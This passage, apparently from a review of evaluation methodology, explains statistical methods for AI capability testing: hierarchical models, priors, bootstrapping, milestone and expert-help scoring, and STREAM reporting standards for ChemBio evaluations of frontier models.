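Partial pooling estimates the effect on each task by combining that task's own result with the average across tasks. Suppose a model raises scores by 0.9 points on average, the true rise varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and one task shows a rise of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.6. The weight on that task's own result is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.2, so the estimate is 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1, about 1.1 points. Pooling would similarly have weakened Marcus's claim that GPT-4 made experts four times more likely to succeed.

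*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models, which Luettgau and colleagues say work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model gives an overall score of about two-thirds, midway between the scores for the two subjects. If a developer had set a threshold of 75%, Claude would have crossed it under the first method but not the second. Luettgau and colleagues also want developers to use the probability that a model has crossed a safety threshold, not a single score, to judge whether it has.

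The priors matter most when data are scarce. The prior that Luettgau and colleagues used in this example favours very small differences between subjects, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 in log odds. Their thousands of questions easily outweighed it. But with 25 answers per subject and scores near 50%, a standard deviation of 0.1 would move each subject's estimate only 6% of the way from the overall average to its own result, compared with 86% for a standard deviation of 1. A narrow prior could therefore hide one task on which a model is dangerous, so analysts should show the results with several priors.

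Their rule for equivalence is also unsafe, because it counts two models as equally capable if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model gets 5 of 10 questions right, for an interval of about 23% to 77%, and another gets 650 of 1,000 right, for an interval of 62% to 68%. Under this rule they would be equivalent, although the small test gives almost no information about the first model. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance avoids this mistake.

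Analysts who don't want to choose priors can use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a version for agents that operate computers. It resamples the scenarios within each app, then the settings within each scenario, then the individual runs. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that a related bootstrap's estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. In a test of how reasoning effort affects agents, the Bayesian estimates were a quarter as sensitive to it. That paper promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. According to the paper, AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models.

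These analyses also suit studies with human participants. The *LearnLM* paper (2024), on Google's AI model for education, used them because the same people rated several systems repeatedly. An overall figure still doesn't replace the detailed results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that averaging can hide how a model does in particular areas, and cites a benchmark on which no model was best in every scenario.

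### Partial progress on unfinished tasks

If no model has ever finished a task, evaluators need a finer scale than pass or fail. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used milestones to record how far a model got, and also scored how much help it needed from an expert. The UK AI Security Institute now uses milestones too, reporting the average number of steps that models complete on its cyber range.

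Milestones don't show whether a model that gets stuck at the third stage could do the fourth. Evaluators can find out by starting the model at each stage with the earlier ones already done. Suppose its success rates at five stages are 90%, 80%, 5%, 90% and 80%. It would finish the whole task 2.6% of the time and usually stop at the third stage. The separate tests show that this stage is the only serious obstacle, so if a new model succeeded there half the time and had the same success rates elsewhere, the completion rate would rise to 26%.

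To measure expert help, an evaluator can let the model suggest several actions at a difficult step and have an expert choose the right one. Choosing one of eight suggestions provides log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. If a model needs such a choice at four steps and is otherwise reliable, it needs 12 bits. If one suggestion in eight is right at each of those steps, its chance of finishing alone is (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096. A later model that needs help at only two steps has a chance of 1 in 64. Both models would probably fail all of ten unaided attempts, but the later one needs only 6 bits of help instead of 12.

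These scores depend on who designed the milestones and who gave the help. A skilled expert may steer the model past problems that nobody recorded, and early milestones may be easy. Partial credit can also make a model look closer to success than it is, which is why Kwa and colleagues preferred pass-or-fail scoring for most of their time horizons.

### What evaluators should publish

Outsiders can repeat an analysis with a different cutoff only if the developer publishes enough detail. The table compares what they need with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard:

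| What outsiders need | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Every score, or the full distribution | The most relevant summary, usually the mean or maximum. A plot of the distribution is optional |
| The cutoff and the reason for it | For full credit, the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, with a brief reason |
| When the developer fixed it | For full credit, whether this was before or after the evaluation |
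| Results at nearby cutoffs | No requirement |
| The smallest effect the study could detect | No requirement, but developers must report the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty |

STREAM's criteria are for benchmarks and were not designed for uplift studies such as OpenAI's, where the missing items matter most. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the mean of about 0.7 standard deviations, or 1.4 points in the invented study. If the researchers only count how many people score 8 or more, the pass rate would have to rise from 7% to about 33% for the same chance of detection.

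STREAM recommends the maximum score because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 runs is typically 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5. Maximums are therefore comparable only when the number of runs is similar.

Publishing the scores should be safe even when publishing the answers is not, because the scores contain no biological information. OpenAI's accuracy results consist of 500 scores, five for each participant. If each row of a published table showed one participant's group and five scores, anyone could recalculate the means, the pass rates at every cutoff and the number of tasks each person passed.

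Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, assessed the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, although Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests.

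OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test. When the test's designers required the models to identify every correct option instead of just one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier scoring had hidden the improvement, though OpenAI had also used an early and slightly different set of questions.

Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, the standard they judged the reports against, and they say reasonable people could disagree with some of their ratings. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the results show what developers chose to disclose without it and can't show whether they have followed it since.
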